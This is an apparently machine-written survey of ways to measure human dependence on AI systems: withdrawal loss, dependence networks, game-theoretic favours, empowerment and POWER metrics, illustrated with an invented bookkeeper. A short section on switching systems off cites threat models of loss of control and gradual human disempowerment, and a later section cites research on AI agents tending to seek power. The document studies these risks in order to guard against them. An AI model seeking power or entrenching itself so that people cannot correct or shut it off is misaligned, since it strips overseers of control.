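# Measuring how far people depend on AI systems to achieve their goals

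## What it means to depend on an AI system for a goal

People depend on an AI system for a goal to the extent that they would be less able to reach that goal if the system were unavailable. A translator may depend on one to meet a deadline, and a hospital may depend on one to fill its operating theatres. Measuring dependence requires estimating how able people are to reach the goal both with the system and without it. This is difficult mainly because only one of these situations exists at any given time.

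*Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* observes that researchers use the terms "dependence", "problematic use" and "addiction" without a common definition. The study treats dependence as a kind of problematic use, in which people hand over thinking they could have done themselves. The definition above is more neutral, because people can depend on something without it being a problem, as most households depend on the electricity grid to cook dinner.

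### Use, trust, reliance and addiction

Use is easily confused with dependence because it is the easiest thing to count. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening but owns a shelf of cookbooks uses it heavily, yet would eat about as well without it. Someone who opens an AI system once a year, for a tax form he could not complete alone, depends on it a good deal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and one of its rating scales covers "reliance and dependency". The scale runs from users who have many other resources and function normally without access to users who cannot function without AI. Both ends are defined by how the user would manage without the system, however many messages they send.

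Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help with a person's goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. A driver may trust her navigation app completely on a road she has driven for ten years, but she doesn't depend on it, because she would get home without it. A claimant may think the benefits office's chatbot is hopeless but have no other way to lodge a claim. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) allows for a person to have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

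Reliance is the behaviour of using a system or following its advice, whether or not the person needs it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, operators may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the example of an alarm clock. A person can rely on the clock and be disappointed if it breaks, but hardly betrayed. Someone who uses the clock every night but would wake at six anyway relies on it without depending on it.

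*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance roughly as following a system's advice when one would have done better without it. In such a case, taking the system away would raise the person's chances of success, so over-reliance is nearly the opposite of dependence, although everyday speech and the paper's title treat them as the same thing. One person can show both with the same system. For example, a doctor whose diagnoses are better overall with AI may still follow its advice and make a mistake she would have avoided alone.

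Addiction is a failure of control, and a person can depend on something without being addicted to it. *Drug dependence is not addiction* reports that nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes physically dependent on them, while about eight percent or fewer of patients on long-term opioid therapy for pain become addicted, and that clinicians who confused the two left people in pain. The parallel with AI is loose, since opioid dependence is a bodily adaptation, but the same distinction applies. A man who talks to a companion app until three in the morning, and wants to stop but fails, has lost control of his use, yet deleting the app would probably help with most of his goals. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) draws the line at whether a person can regulate their engagement, and cautions that even heavy use of conversational AI may stay purposeful and controlled.

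de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, apply a similar scheme to 119 software practitioners. Most of the respondents described what the study calls functional dependence, and few reported trouble in moderating their use. But the study counts a tool as an object of dependence once people build it into their routine because it is useful, efficient or necessary. An engineer who could work just as well without the tool might meet that description. The survey is decent evidence of habit, and weaker evidence of how much anyone would lose.

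### Goals, plans, substitutes and two kinds of power

Measuring whether someone is "less able to reach a goal" requires more precise terms. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses about the simplest possible definition of a goal, a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. For example, "do the payroll" is the set of all states in which every employee has the right sum in the bank by the last working day of the month. Attainment is therefore yes or no, which is convenient but somewhat crude. If a person can get the payroll out only by working three nights in a row, that still counts as full success. Anyone who cares about the overtime has to include it in the goal ("on time and without overtime").

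A plan is the steps by which a person intends to reach a goal, including who or what performs each step. Two people with the same goal can depend on the same AI system to different degrees if one of them has given it a step that nobody else can do. A substitute is another way to reach the same goal: a rival AI system, another person, older software or one's own effort. The idea of substitutes goes back at least to the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 work on power and dependence. According to *A theory on power in networks* (2015), alternatives in Emerson's account are other ways to reach the goal outside the relationship in question, above all through relationships with other people.

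The attainment probability is the chance that a person reaches a given goal under stated conditions. Heitzig and Potham also discount it, so that a goal attained later counts for less; the example below leaves the discount out. The withdrawal loss is then a subtraction:

withdrawal loss = attainment probability with the system − attainment probability without it

A loss of zero means the person does not depend on the system for that goal, and a negative loss means they would do better without it. The scale also allows for the older distinction, discussed in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019), between strong dependence, where one agent needs another, and weak dependence, where it is only better off with the other's help.

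All of this concerns what philosophers call "power to", the capacity to do or bring about things. It differs from "power over", which Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes roughly as the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who does not disempower the players by deciding on training and positions with the team's consent and for its good. Only illegitimate power over others always means a loss for them. One person's power to do something need not mean a loss for anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain as well.

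A withdrawal loss concerns a person's power to achieve their goals. It does not by itself show that anyone has power over that person. Bad weather, for example, can destroy a farmer's harvest without giving anyone power over the farmer. A company that controls the system and can threaten to withdraw it may have such power, but showing this requires further facts about the company and its choices.

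### Why dependence matters for switching a system off

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have a particular reason to want a measure of dependence. If people cannot switch a system off without great loss, they will find it hard to correct, even when they know something is wrong with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how the people in charge may see that a system ought to go offline but refuse to act because revenue or critical services depend on it.

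The same reasoning applies to whole societies. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the most visible downsides of restraining AI will grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that this spread could cause a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

These arguments describe a mechanism, and its effect in a given firm or country depends on the size of the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* denies that the outcome is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, people who have kept their skills, and tested changeover procedures all make an interruption less harmful. Each of these remedies works by raising the probability of attaining the goal without the system, so a measure of dependence would give some idea of whether they are working.

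### One bookkeeper and three answers

This example and its figures are invented. A bookkeeper at a small firm has four goals for the coming month: to run the payroll, file the tax return, close the accounts and submit a loan application to the bank. She works with an AI system, A, which reads the invoices, prepares the filings and drafts the cash-flow forecast that the bank requires. A rival system, B, is on the market. The table shows her attainment probability for each goal in four conditions.

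| Goal | With A | A gone, current plan kept | A gone, rival B available | No AI at all, free to re-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Tax return | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Closing the accounts | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Loan application | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Average withdrawal loss | – | 0.76 | 0.055 | 0.435 |

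If she keeps to her current plan without A, the steps she had given it stay undone. She succeeds only where A had already finished its share, and the loan application is certain to fail because she can't send it to the bank without the forecast. If she can use B, she moves her files across and loses little. If she has no AI at all, she goes back to spreadsheets and an old payroll package, and spends a good deal of her own time on the work.

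The average losses come from subtracting each column from the column for A, goal by goal:

- A gone, current plan kept: (0.69 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.76
- A gone, rival B available: (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.055
- No AI at all, free to re-plan: (0.09 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.435

On a single day, with the same four goals, her dependence on AI is 0.76, 0.055 or 0.435, according to which of three meanings "without the system" has. The largest figure is almost fourteen times the smallest. The 0.76 applies to an outage at nine in the morning, before she has had time to think. The 0.055 is her dependence on one system, the loss if A disappears and everything else stays available, which matters if A's maker goes bankrupt. The 0.435 is her dependence on AI as a class, the loss if every AI system goes at once. She would therefore lose very little if an authority gave her notice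 and took A offline for safety reasons, but a halt to all AI would take away nearly half of what she can now expect to achieve.

Losing every AI system sets her back less than losing only A under a fixed plan. The columns differ both in which systems she loses and in how she may respond, and here the freedom to re-plan outweighs the additional loss of B.

The goal that looks most exposed also depends on the condition. It is the tax return when her plan is fixed (a loss of 0.85) and the loan application when she has no AI at all (0.70). The loss for payroll falls from 0.69 with the plan fixed to 0.09 with no AI, because she knows how to run it by hand once she is free to change her plan. She runs payroll every month and files the tax return once a year, so counting how often she uses A would suggest that she depends on it most for payroll, the goal for which she needs AI least.

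The average also has a weakness, which is that it weights all four goals equally. Her colleagues, who want their wages, might well object to this. Changing the weights would change all three losses, but it wouldn't determine which of the three columns to use.

Every measure of dependence therefore needs to specify its "without" condition, including what disappears, what stays available, what the person may change, and how long she has to change it. Published measures often leave some of this open. The summary of the scale that Sharma and colleagues used has "without access" at one end and "without AI" at the other, so a user who could switch to a rival assistant within the hour might be placed at different points on the scale depending on how one reads it. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI* was more careful, and had 1,869 Chinese university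 students name the AI tool they had used most in the past month and then answer with that tool in mind. But one of its items concerns feeling frustrated or irritable when generative AI is unavailable, which is different from failing to hand in an essay. Hunter and colleagues criticize a more basic gap in research on over-reliance, which is that many existing measures do not compare how well people do with and without AI.

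There are three main approaches to measuring dependence. The first treats it as a relation between a person's goals, plans and alternatives, and looks for the steps that only the system can perform. The second is goal-agnostic. It estimates how much of her power to reach many possible goals she would lose without the system, whichever goals she actually has. The third is behavioural, and examines how people use AI, when they follow its advice, and what happens to their work when it is taken away. The approaches differ on four questions: which substitutes count, what happens to a measure when goals and plans change, what anyone can know when those goals and plans are hidden, and when dependence gives someone else power over the dependent person.

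## Dependence as a relation between goals, plans and alternatives

The bookkeeper's employer could infer from an average withdrawal loss of 0.435 that she depends heavily on AI, but not what to do about it. It would be more useful for him to know that she depends on A to draft the cash-flow forecast, and that the loan application can't go ahead without the forecast. He could then license B as well, or pay for her to learn to write forecasts. A statement of this kind identifies a person, a goal, a step in a plan and the people or systems that can perform that step. The relational approach treats dependence as a set of such facts, and any overall figure as only a summary of them.

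Sociologists first used this approach to study relations between people. Computer scientists later adapted it to multi-agent systems, in which programs or robots pursue their own goals and sometimes need each other's help.

### Emerson's definition

According to *A theory on power in networks*, Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that it is empty to say someone has power until one adds over whom. Power belongs to a relation between two parties and lies in the other party's dependence. Suppose that Ben can help or hinder some of Ann's goals. Her dependence on him rises in proportion to her "motivational investment" in those goals, which is roughly how much she wants them. It falls in proportion to how available the goals are to her outside their relation. Ben's power over Ann is the same quantity seen from his side:

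power of Ben over Ann = dependence of Ann on Ben

This is plausible for two people who bargain with each other, but less obvious for a bookkeeper and her software, which may have no use for whatever power it has over her.

The withdrawal loss captures Emerson's second factor, availability, because it compares her chances with and without the system. His first factor, how much she cares about each goal, has to be included through the weights, which have so far been equal. Suppose that the firm will close without the loan, and that she cares about the application three times as much as about each of the other goals. Her chances stay the same, but her loss when A disappears and B is available rises from 0.055 to 0.07, and her loss without any AI rises from 0.435 to about 0.52. A person can therefore become less dependent either by finding another route to the goal or by caring less about it.

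### What one more alternative does

Sociologists who study exchange often use small networks in which each person can close a deal with only one of their neighbours. *A theory on power in networks* analyses several of these networks.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are in a row, and each can deal only with their immediate neighbours. Ben can play Ann and Cara off against each other because neither has another partner. If Dan joins the row next to Cara, Ben still has two possible partners and Ann still has one, but Ben is weaker than before because Cara can turn to Dan if Ben asks too much. If Eve then joins next to Dan, Cara is in the middle of a row of five. Ben and Dan are in stronger positions than Cara, because each has a neighbour with no other partner, while Cara has to bargain with both of them. The usual measures of centrality nonetheless rank Cara highest.

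The paper proposes an equation for this. A person's power is the sum, over all neighbours, of one divided by the neighbour's power:

x_i = Σ 1/x_j

Having many neighbours increases a person's power, and having weak ones increases it more. The equation has no exact solution for the rows of three and four. In the row of three, Ann and Cara would each have a power of 1/x_Ben, so Ben's power would be x_Ben + x_Ben, which is impossible because it is twice itself. One remedy in the paper is to give everyone a small amount of power, α, that doesn't come from the network, so that x_i = α/x_i + Σ 1/x_j. Solving this with α = 0.1 gives the following figures.

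| People in the row | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.45 | 4.51 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Four | 0.63 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.63 | – |
| Five | 0.49 | 3.45 | 0.72 | 3.45 | 0.49 |

Dan's arrival cuts Ben's power by more than half and slightly improves Ann's position, even though Ann may never have met Dan. The sizes of these changes are not very meaningful, because Ben's figure in the row of three, for example, grows without limit as α shrinks. But Ben is still strongest in the row of three and weakest in the row of four at smaller values of α.

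Only part of this carries over to AI systems. The rule of one deal per person suits goods that run out, and the paper applies its equation to Europe's natural gas pipelines, where gas that goes to one country can't go to another. A can serve the bookkeeper and ten thousand other customers on the same morning, so nobody gains power over her by threatening to serve someone else instead, unless A's maker is short of computing capacity. Her alternatives matter as much as Cara's do, since having B on the market reduces her loss if A becomes unavailable from 0.435 to 0.055.

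### Computing a dependence network

From the early 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte, Maria Miceli, Jaime Sichman and others developed what they called dependence theory. It was meant to explain why an autonomous agent would deal with others at all, and the answer was that it has goals it can't reach alone. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the theory into a procedure that a program can run. In outline, it goes like this:

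1. Make an entry for every agent, listing the goals it has, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and the plans it knows. A plan is a goal together with a sequence of actions and the resources that each action uses.
2. Pick one agent and one goal. If the agent doesn't have that goal, or knows no plan for it, stop.
3. Go through the plans. If the agent can perform every action in at least one of them, it is autonomous for the goal. If every plan contains an action it can't perform, it is dependent.
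4. For each missing action, find the agents who can perform it, and draw a line to each of them from the agent who needs it.
5. Check whether those agents need anything in return.

The lines make up the dependence network. Each represents a dependence that exists whether or not anyone knows about it, including the agent who depends on another.

Sichman and Demazeau also give a looser verbal definition, on which an agent depends on anyone who can help it reach a goal or prevent it from doing so. The bookkeeper would then depend on every hacker who could wreck the payroll. The procedure is narrower and more useful because it draws a line from her only to those who can do something she needs and can't do herself.

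Their example is a researcher who wants to write a paper on social simulation and another on a multi-agent approach to it. He can write the section on simulation and knows Microsoft Word, but he can't write about the foundations of multi-agent systems and has never learned LaTeX, a typesetting language. He is autonomous for the simulation paper because one of his two plans for it uses Word. He is dependent for the other paper, but if nobody else in the laboratory can write the section on foundations, he has nobody to depend on. In that case he chooses the simulation paper, even if the other paper's conference is more prestigious.

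Two specialists in multi-agent systems then join the laboratory, which makes the second paper possible and adds two lines to his network. He now depends on colleagues, whereas before he depended on nobody, and he is better off for it. A withdrawal loss also rises from zero when help arrives, because before then there was no help to withdraw. Similarly, a shopkeeper who could never program may now run her own web shop with an AI system's help. She depends on the system completely for that goal, but she hasn't lost any ability. Measured dependence can therefore rise while people become able to do more, and finding out whether they have also lost skills requires a separate comparison with the past.

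The procedure treats actions and resources separately. Someone who needs the Portuguese for an English word can ask a bilingual friend to translate it, or can borrow the friend's dictionary. Sichman and Demazeau think that performing an action burdens a helper more than lending a resource, because it interrupts the helper's own work.

For AI systems, the distinction also matters because it changes whom or what the user depends on. If A counts as an agent that reads invoices, the bookkeeper depends on A. If A counts as a resource, she depends on the company that controls it. If her firm ran a copy of the model on its own machines, she would depend on her employer. The withdrawal loss is the same in all three cases, but different people could cause the withdrawal.

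### Who needs whom in return

A dependence in the network is unilateral when one agent needs another who needs nothing from it. It is mutual when two agents need each other for the same goal, as when two people have to carry a piano upstairs, and this favours cooperation. It is reciprocal when they need each other for different goals, as when an accountant checks a mechanic's accounts and the mechanic repairs the accountant's car, and this favours exchange.

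Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, extend the theory to societies of people and artificial agents, and use these two-way relations to estimate how well placed an agent is to negotiate. For a given task, they look at everyone who could perform it and who also needs something that the agent can do. For each such helper they multiply the helper's ability at the agent's task by the agent's ability at the helper's task, and then add up the products. (Each product also has a divisor, which the calculation here sets to one.)

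Suppose that an accountant down the corridor could file the bookkeeper's tax return with a probability of 0.9, and needs her to chase his unpaid invoices, which she can do with a probability of 0.8. He contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to her negotiating potential. Systems A and B contribute nothing, at least if they are treated as tools without goals, because they need nothing from her. If both systems vanished, her chance of filing the return would drop from 0.95 to 0.40 (excluding the accountant's help), but her negotiating potential would stay at 0.72. The formula is therefore no substitute for a withdrawal loss, because it measures how much she has to trade with. A system's maker could contribute to her negotiating potential, since it wants her subscription.

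### When is a person able to do something alone?

Under Sichman and Demazeau's procedure, the bookkeeper counts as autonomous if she can perform every action in at least one plan she knows, however unlikely that plan is to succeed. She knows at least three plans for the tax return: let A prepare the filing, let B prepare it, or do all of it herself in a spreadsheet. She can perform every action in the spreadsheet plan, so she counts as autonomous, even though that plan works only four times in ten. She also counts as autonomous for the loan application, where her chance of success without AI is one in ten.

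Falcone and Castelfranchi deal with this by giving each agent a degree of ability, which is its probability of succeeding at a task. An agent has the power to do the task if its degree of ability is above a high threshold, and lacks that power if it is below a lower one. Between the thresholds, the definition leaves open whether the agent has the power. One agent objectively depends on another for a task when it lacks the power to do it and the other has that power. Falcone and Castelfranchi don't set values for the thresholds. If they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the bookkeeper's chance of succeeding with A is taken as A's ability, she depends on A only for the loan application. She can run the payroll alone, and the tax return and the accounts fall between the thresholds.

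The result is sensitive to the thresholds. If the upper threshold is 0.85, A no longer counts as having the power to get the loan application through, because it succeeds only 80 percent of the time. Her dependence on A then disappears from the network, although this is the goal for which losing all AI would hurt her most.

The formula also doesn't match the wording around it. In words, Falcone and Castelfranchi include cases where the agent's own means are merely "less convenient to use". On that reading, she depends on A for the payroll as well, since running it by hand takes longer. Whether such cases count matters a lot, because most everyday use of AI is for things that people could do themselves with more trouble.

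The distinction between strong and weak dependence handles these cases better. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* frames it as a matter of what an agent believes, but it is easy to restate in terms of attainment probabilities, leaving the beliefs out. Write p for the probability with the system and q for the probability without it:

- strong dependence: p > 0 and q = 0
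- weak dependence: p > q > 0

The example has four goals and three conditions without A, which makes twelve comparisons. Only the loan application shows strong dependence, and only when A disappears and her plan stays fixed. All the other comparisons show weak dependence, from the payroll with B available (a loss of 0.02) to the tax return under the fixed plan (a loss of 0.85). Few people would call both of those weak in the ordinary sense. If the definition were relaxed to treat any chance of 0.10 or less as no chance, the tax return under the fixed plan and the loan application without any AI would also count as strong.

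The table shows how the definitions classify her when all AI systems are gone.

| Goal | Her chance without AI | Yes-or-no procedure | Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 | Strong or weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 0.90 | Autonomous | Not dependent | Weak |
| Tax return | 0.40 | Autonomous | Undecided | Weak |
| Closing the accounts | 0.50 | Autonomous | Undecided | Weak |
| Loan application | 0.10 | Autonomous | Dependent | Weak, or strong if 0.10 counts as no chance |

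These definitions disagree only because they apply different cutoffs to the same probabilities. Where the probabilities are known, it is better to report the loss itself and use the labels only in informal discussion.

### Any one of them, or all of them

The labels lose information about size, but the network shows how several dependences combine, which a single withdrawal loss doesn't. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish OR-dependence, in which an agent needs help from any one of several others, from AND-dependence, in which it needs help from all of them.

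Either A or B can prepare the bookkeeper's tax return, but the owner of the firm has to sign it. If A becomes unavailable, the bookkeeper loses little because she can use B, but she can't file the return without the owner's signature.

Suppose that A and B are each out of order one day in twenty, and that their failures have nothing to do with each other. If either will do, she is stuck only when both fail, which happens one day in 400. If her plan needs both, say because A reads the invoices and B checks the tax codes, something is missing on nearly one day in ten. The same two systems, with the same reliability, leave her very safe or rather exposed depending on how her plan combines them. (If both run in the same data centre, one day in 400 is far too optimistic.)

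The relational approach has an advantage for making an organisation more robust, because an employer who knows only that staff use two AI systems for tax work can't tell whether the second is a backup for the first or whether the work stops if either one fails.

Since the pattern varies with the plan, some later work includes the plan in the description of each dependence. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) labels every dependence with the agent, the goal and the plan by which the agent would reach it. In its example, a group of robots has four tasks and can perform the first in two ways, each of which requires its own set of partners. Similarly, the bookkeeper depends on A for her tax return under one plan, on B under another, and on neither if she uses the spreadsheet.

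### Turning the network into a number

People who compare firms, or track one firm over several years, will still want a number. A simple rule is to weight each goal by its importance, which Sichman and Demazeau's entries already include. When an agent needs help with a goal, each of the n possible helpers receives the goal's weight divided by n if any one of them would do, or the full weight if the agent needs them all. The agent's degree of dependence on a helper is the sum of what that helper receives across all goals.

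Suppose each of the bookkeeper's goals has a weight of 0.25, and she needs help with a goal if her own chance of achieving it is below 0.75. A system counts as a helper if it raises her chance to at least 0.75. She needs no help with the payroll. A and B both qualify as helpers for the tax return and the accounts, so each gets 0.125 for each of those goals. Only A qualifies for the loan application, because B raises her chance only to 0.70, so A gets the full 0.25.

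- Degree of dependence on A: 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.50
- Degree of dependence on B: 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25

If B's makers improved its forecasts slightly, raising her chance with B from 0.70 to 0.76, her dependence on A would drop to 0.375.

The 0.50 is about nine times her withdrawal loss of 0.055 when A goes and B stays. This is mostly because dividing by n counts a rival as half a replacement, even when either system can do the whole job and losing one loses almost nothing. So the rule is better read as a way of sharing out credit for the help she gets than as a forecast of what would happen in an outage. The Shapley value, from game theory, shares out credit more carefully. The rule is also easy to compute, and adding up everyone's degrees shows which system a whole firm depends on most.

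### Dependence as needing a favour

Game theory can define dependence without a list of plans. In *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, Grossi and Turrini (2010) start from the idea that one player depends on another for an outcome when that outcome requires the other to do them a favour. More precisely, player i depends on player j in a given outcome if j's move is the best one for i, given what everyone else does. This is an ordinary best response, except that the player who moves and the player who benefits may be different. A stricter version requires j's move to be the best for i whatever the others do.

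They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

D is always better for Row and R is always better for Column, so each gets 1. Neither depends on the other in this case, since each is only pursuing their own interests. When Row plays D and Column plays L, Row gets 3 and Column gets nothing. Row depends on Column here, because Column could do better by switching to R but plays L, which benefits Row. When they play U and L, each is doing the other a favour and both get 2.

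Grossi and Turrini call this last pattern a cycle. A cycle can include more than two players, with the first helping the second, the second helping the third, and so on until the last helps the first. Dependence theorists had long regarded cycles as the condition for cooperation, mostly without proof. Grossi and Turrini argue for this by letting players swap moves. If Row chooses for Column and Column chooses for Row, Row will always pick L, which gives Row 2 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1. Column will pick U for the same reason, so the exchange of favours that was unstable in the original game is an equilibrium in the swapped one.

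The definition can be applied to AI systems without deciding whether they have preferences, because whether i depends on j is determined by i's preferences and the moves open to j, not by what j wants. For example, the bookkeeper depends on A in the outcome where A works, whether or not A has preferences. The argument about cycles requires both sides to have preferences, so it doesn't extend to A as easily.

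The definition is less good at telling serious dependence from trivial dependence. A spellchecker that saves her one typo a year meets it just as A does. The definition even covers cases where nothing is at stake. In another of Grossi and Turrini's examples, three jurors vote on a defendant. When only the third votes guilty, the other two both count as depending on her, even though each gets a payoff of 1 whichever way she votes and would lose nothing if she changed her vote. They count because a best move only has to be at least as good as the alternatives. Requiring it to be strictly better would exclude such cases, but not the spellchecker.

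### The lists that have to come first

Computing a dependence network requires a list of each person's goals and a list of the plans that could achieve them. For robots this is easy enough, because their designers write both lists. Sichman and Demazeau assume that every agent has complete and correct knowledge of its own goals, abilities and plans, even if it is wrong about other agents. They also assume that agents don't invent plans, but use ones they already have or adopt ones that a partner proposes. Even under these assumptions, working through every agent's plans from every other agent's point of view takes too much computation. Sichman and Demazeau therefore have each agent start with its own plans and consider a partner's plans only after finding that the two need each other.

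Grossi and Turrini's definition doesn't require a list of plans, but it requires a list of every move open to each player and each player's ranking of every possible outcome. For an office of twenty people, compiling this information is hardly less work than listing the plans.

The results depend on the lists being complete. Suppose the bookkeeper has forgotten the old payroll package on her computer and tells an interviewer that A is the only way she knows to run the payroll. The network then shows her as dependent on A for a goal she could reach nine times out of ten without AI. An omitted goal causes the opposite error. If she also uses A to answer letters from French suppliers, but nobody records this goal, the network shows no dependence for it, even if she can't read French.

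## Dependence as a loss of power to reach many possible goals

Goal-agnostic measures replace the list of a person's actual goals with a broad set of goals that she might have. They estimate how well she could pursue each one, and combine the estimates into a single figure for her power. Her dependence on a system is then another subtraction:

dependence = power with the system − power without it

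If the set includes answering letters in French, the bookkeeper's loss will reflect it, even if nobody recorded that goal.

### Why count goals that a person may not have?

People's actual goals adapt to what they think they can get. Suppose A disappears, the bookkeeper sees no way to produce the forecast, and after a few months she stops wanting the loan. A measure based only on her current goals would then leave out the loan application and show a smaller loss, even though she can do no more than before. In Emerson's account, too, caring less about a goal reduces dependence. A measure based on possible goals would show the same loss as before.

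People also value abilities before they know whether they will want to use them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of money, which is useful for many goals, and the opposite example of a restrained person, who has little power because most goals are harder to pursue under restraint. A prisoner who wants only to sleep can do everything he wants, but hardly anyone would call him powerful. The economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach" judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and it inspired Heitzig and Potham to define power in a similar way.

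This approach could also avoid the need to collect a particular person's goals, which may change and are hard to infer. Heitzig and Potham expect that statistical data about what people in general want will mostly be enough.

These arguments are most convincing for long periods and large groups. A regulator who wants to know how a country would cope without AI in ten years can't use a list of this month's goals, but an employer who needs to know whether wages will go out on Friday should use one.

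### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that borrows from the theory of communication. Engineers describe a telephone line by its capacity, the most information that can pass through it. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as the line. An agent's actions go in at one end, and what its sensors record some time later comes out at the other. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of this channel:

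empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and S′ is what the sensors record afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much an observer could learn about the action from the result. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, p(a). The formula uses the frequencies that make the mutual information largest, so empowerment describes what an agent could do rather than what it usually does.

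Empowerment is measured in bits. A person has one bit of empowerment over a lamp if its switch works, and none if the switch is disconnected. If the lamp does the opposite of what she chose one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, because the lamp's state no longer reliably shows her choice. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that perfect control over N distinguishable states amounts to log2 N bits.

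Dependence on an AI system can be measured as the empowerment a person would lose without it. Suppose the bookkeeper can put the firm's books into 8 distinguishable states by herself and 64 with A. Her empowerment is 3 bits without A and 6 bits with it, so her dependence on A is 3 bits.

Some evidence suggests that this quantity matters to people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. But the quantity is hard to calculate. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers usually approximate it.

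A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't include goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant which maximises a person's empowerment can reject an interface that would let her reach every goal she might have, and choose one that gives her vast influence over things irrelevant to any goal. For example, a program that lets the bookkeeper choose among 1,024 background colours for her spreadsheet adds 10 bits of empowerment, while one that lets her decide whether to send the tax return adds 1 bit, so by this measure she depends ten times as much on the colour program.

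### POWER as average success

Turner and colleagues studied whether AI agents would tend to seek power. They adopted a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their definition, which they call POWER, also applies to people.

In this framework, a goal is a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. For each reward function, one works out the optimal value V*, the total reward that a perfect planner could collect from the present state onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. POWER is roughly the average of these values over many reward functions:

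POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because that is the average reward of the only state it can be in. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. If the agent can stay in one state but visit the other only every second step, its POWER is between these values, at 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

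With n lasting outcomes to choose from, the figure is n/(n + 1). If the bookkeeper can choose among nine lasting outcomes with A and only four without it, her dependence is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If she has only one without A, her dependence is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the dead end has the highest POWER if the only reward function considered is one that rewards being there. They respond by proving that, when the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions. This helps rank situations, but a measure of dependence also needs the size of the difference, which the theorem doesn't determine.

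Empowerment and POWER are both calculated as if people make the best possible use of their options, though Turner and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. If a system only adds options, removing it can therefore never increase either measure. This means neither measure can detect over-reliance, because an ideal user would ignore bad advice.

### From capability to individual power

Heitzig and Potham build their metric in two steps. The first is the capability C(s, g), which describes how well a person in state s could attain goal g if she were pursuing it:

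- C = 1 if the goal already holds
- C = 0 if the process has ended without it
- C = γ × the average C of the next state, in all other cases

This is the probability of attaining a goal, discounted for delay. The average is over what the person would probably do, including her habits and mistakes, rather than what a perfect planner would do. Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms and choose the simplest version that satisfies them.

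The second step combines the capabilities into individual power:

I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals in the set, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If a person is certain to attain whichever one of k goals she chooses, her power is log2 k bits.

This form follows from seven axioms. Four of them imply that the formula is a sum with one term per goal: the names of the goals must not matter, power must rise smoothly whenever a capability rises, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal must not change power.

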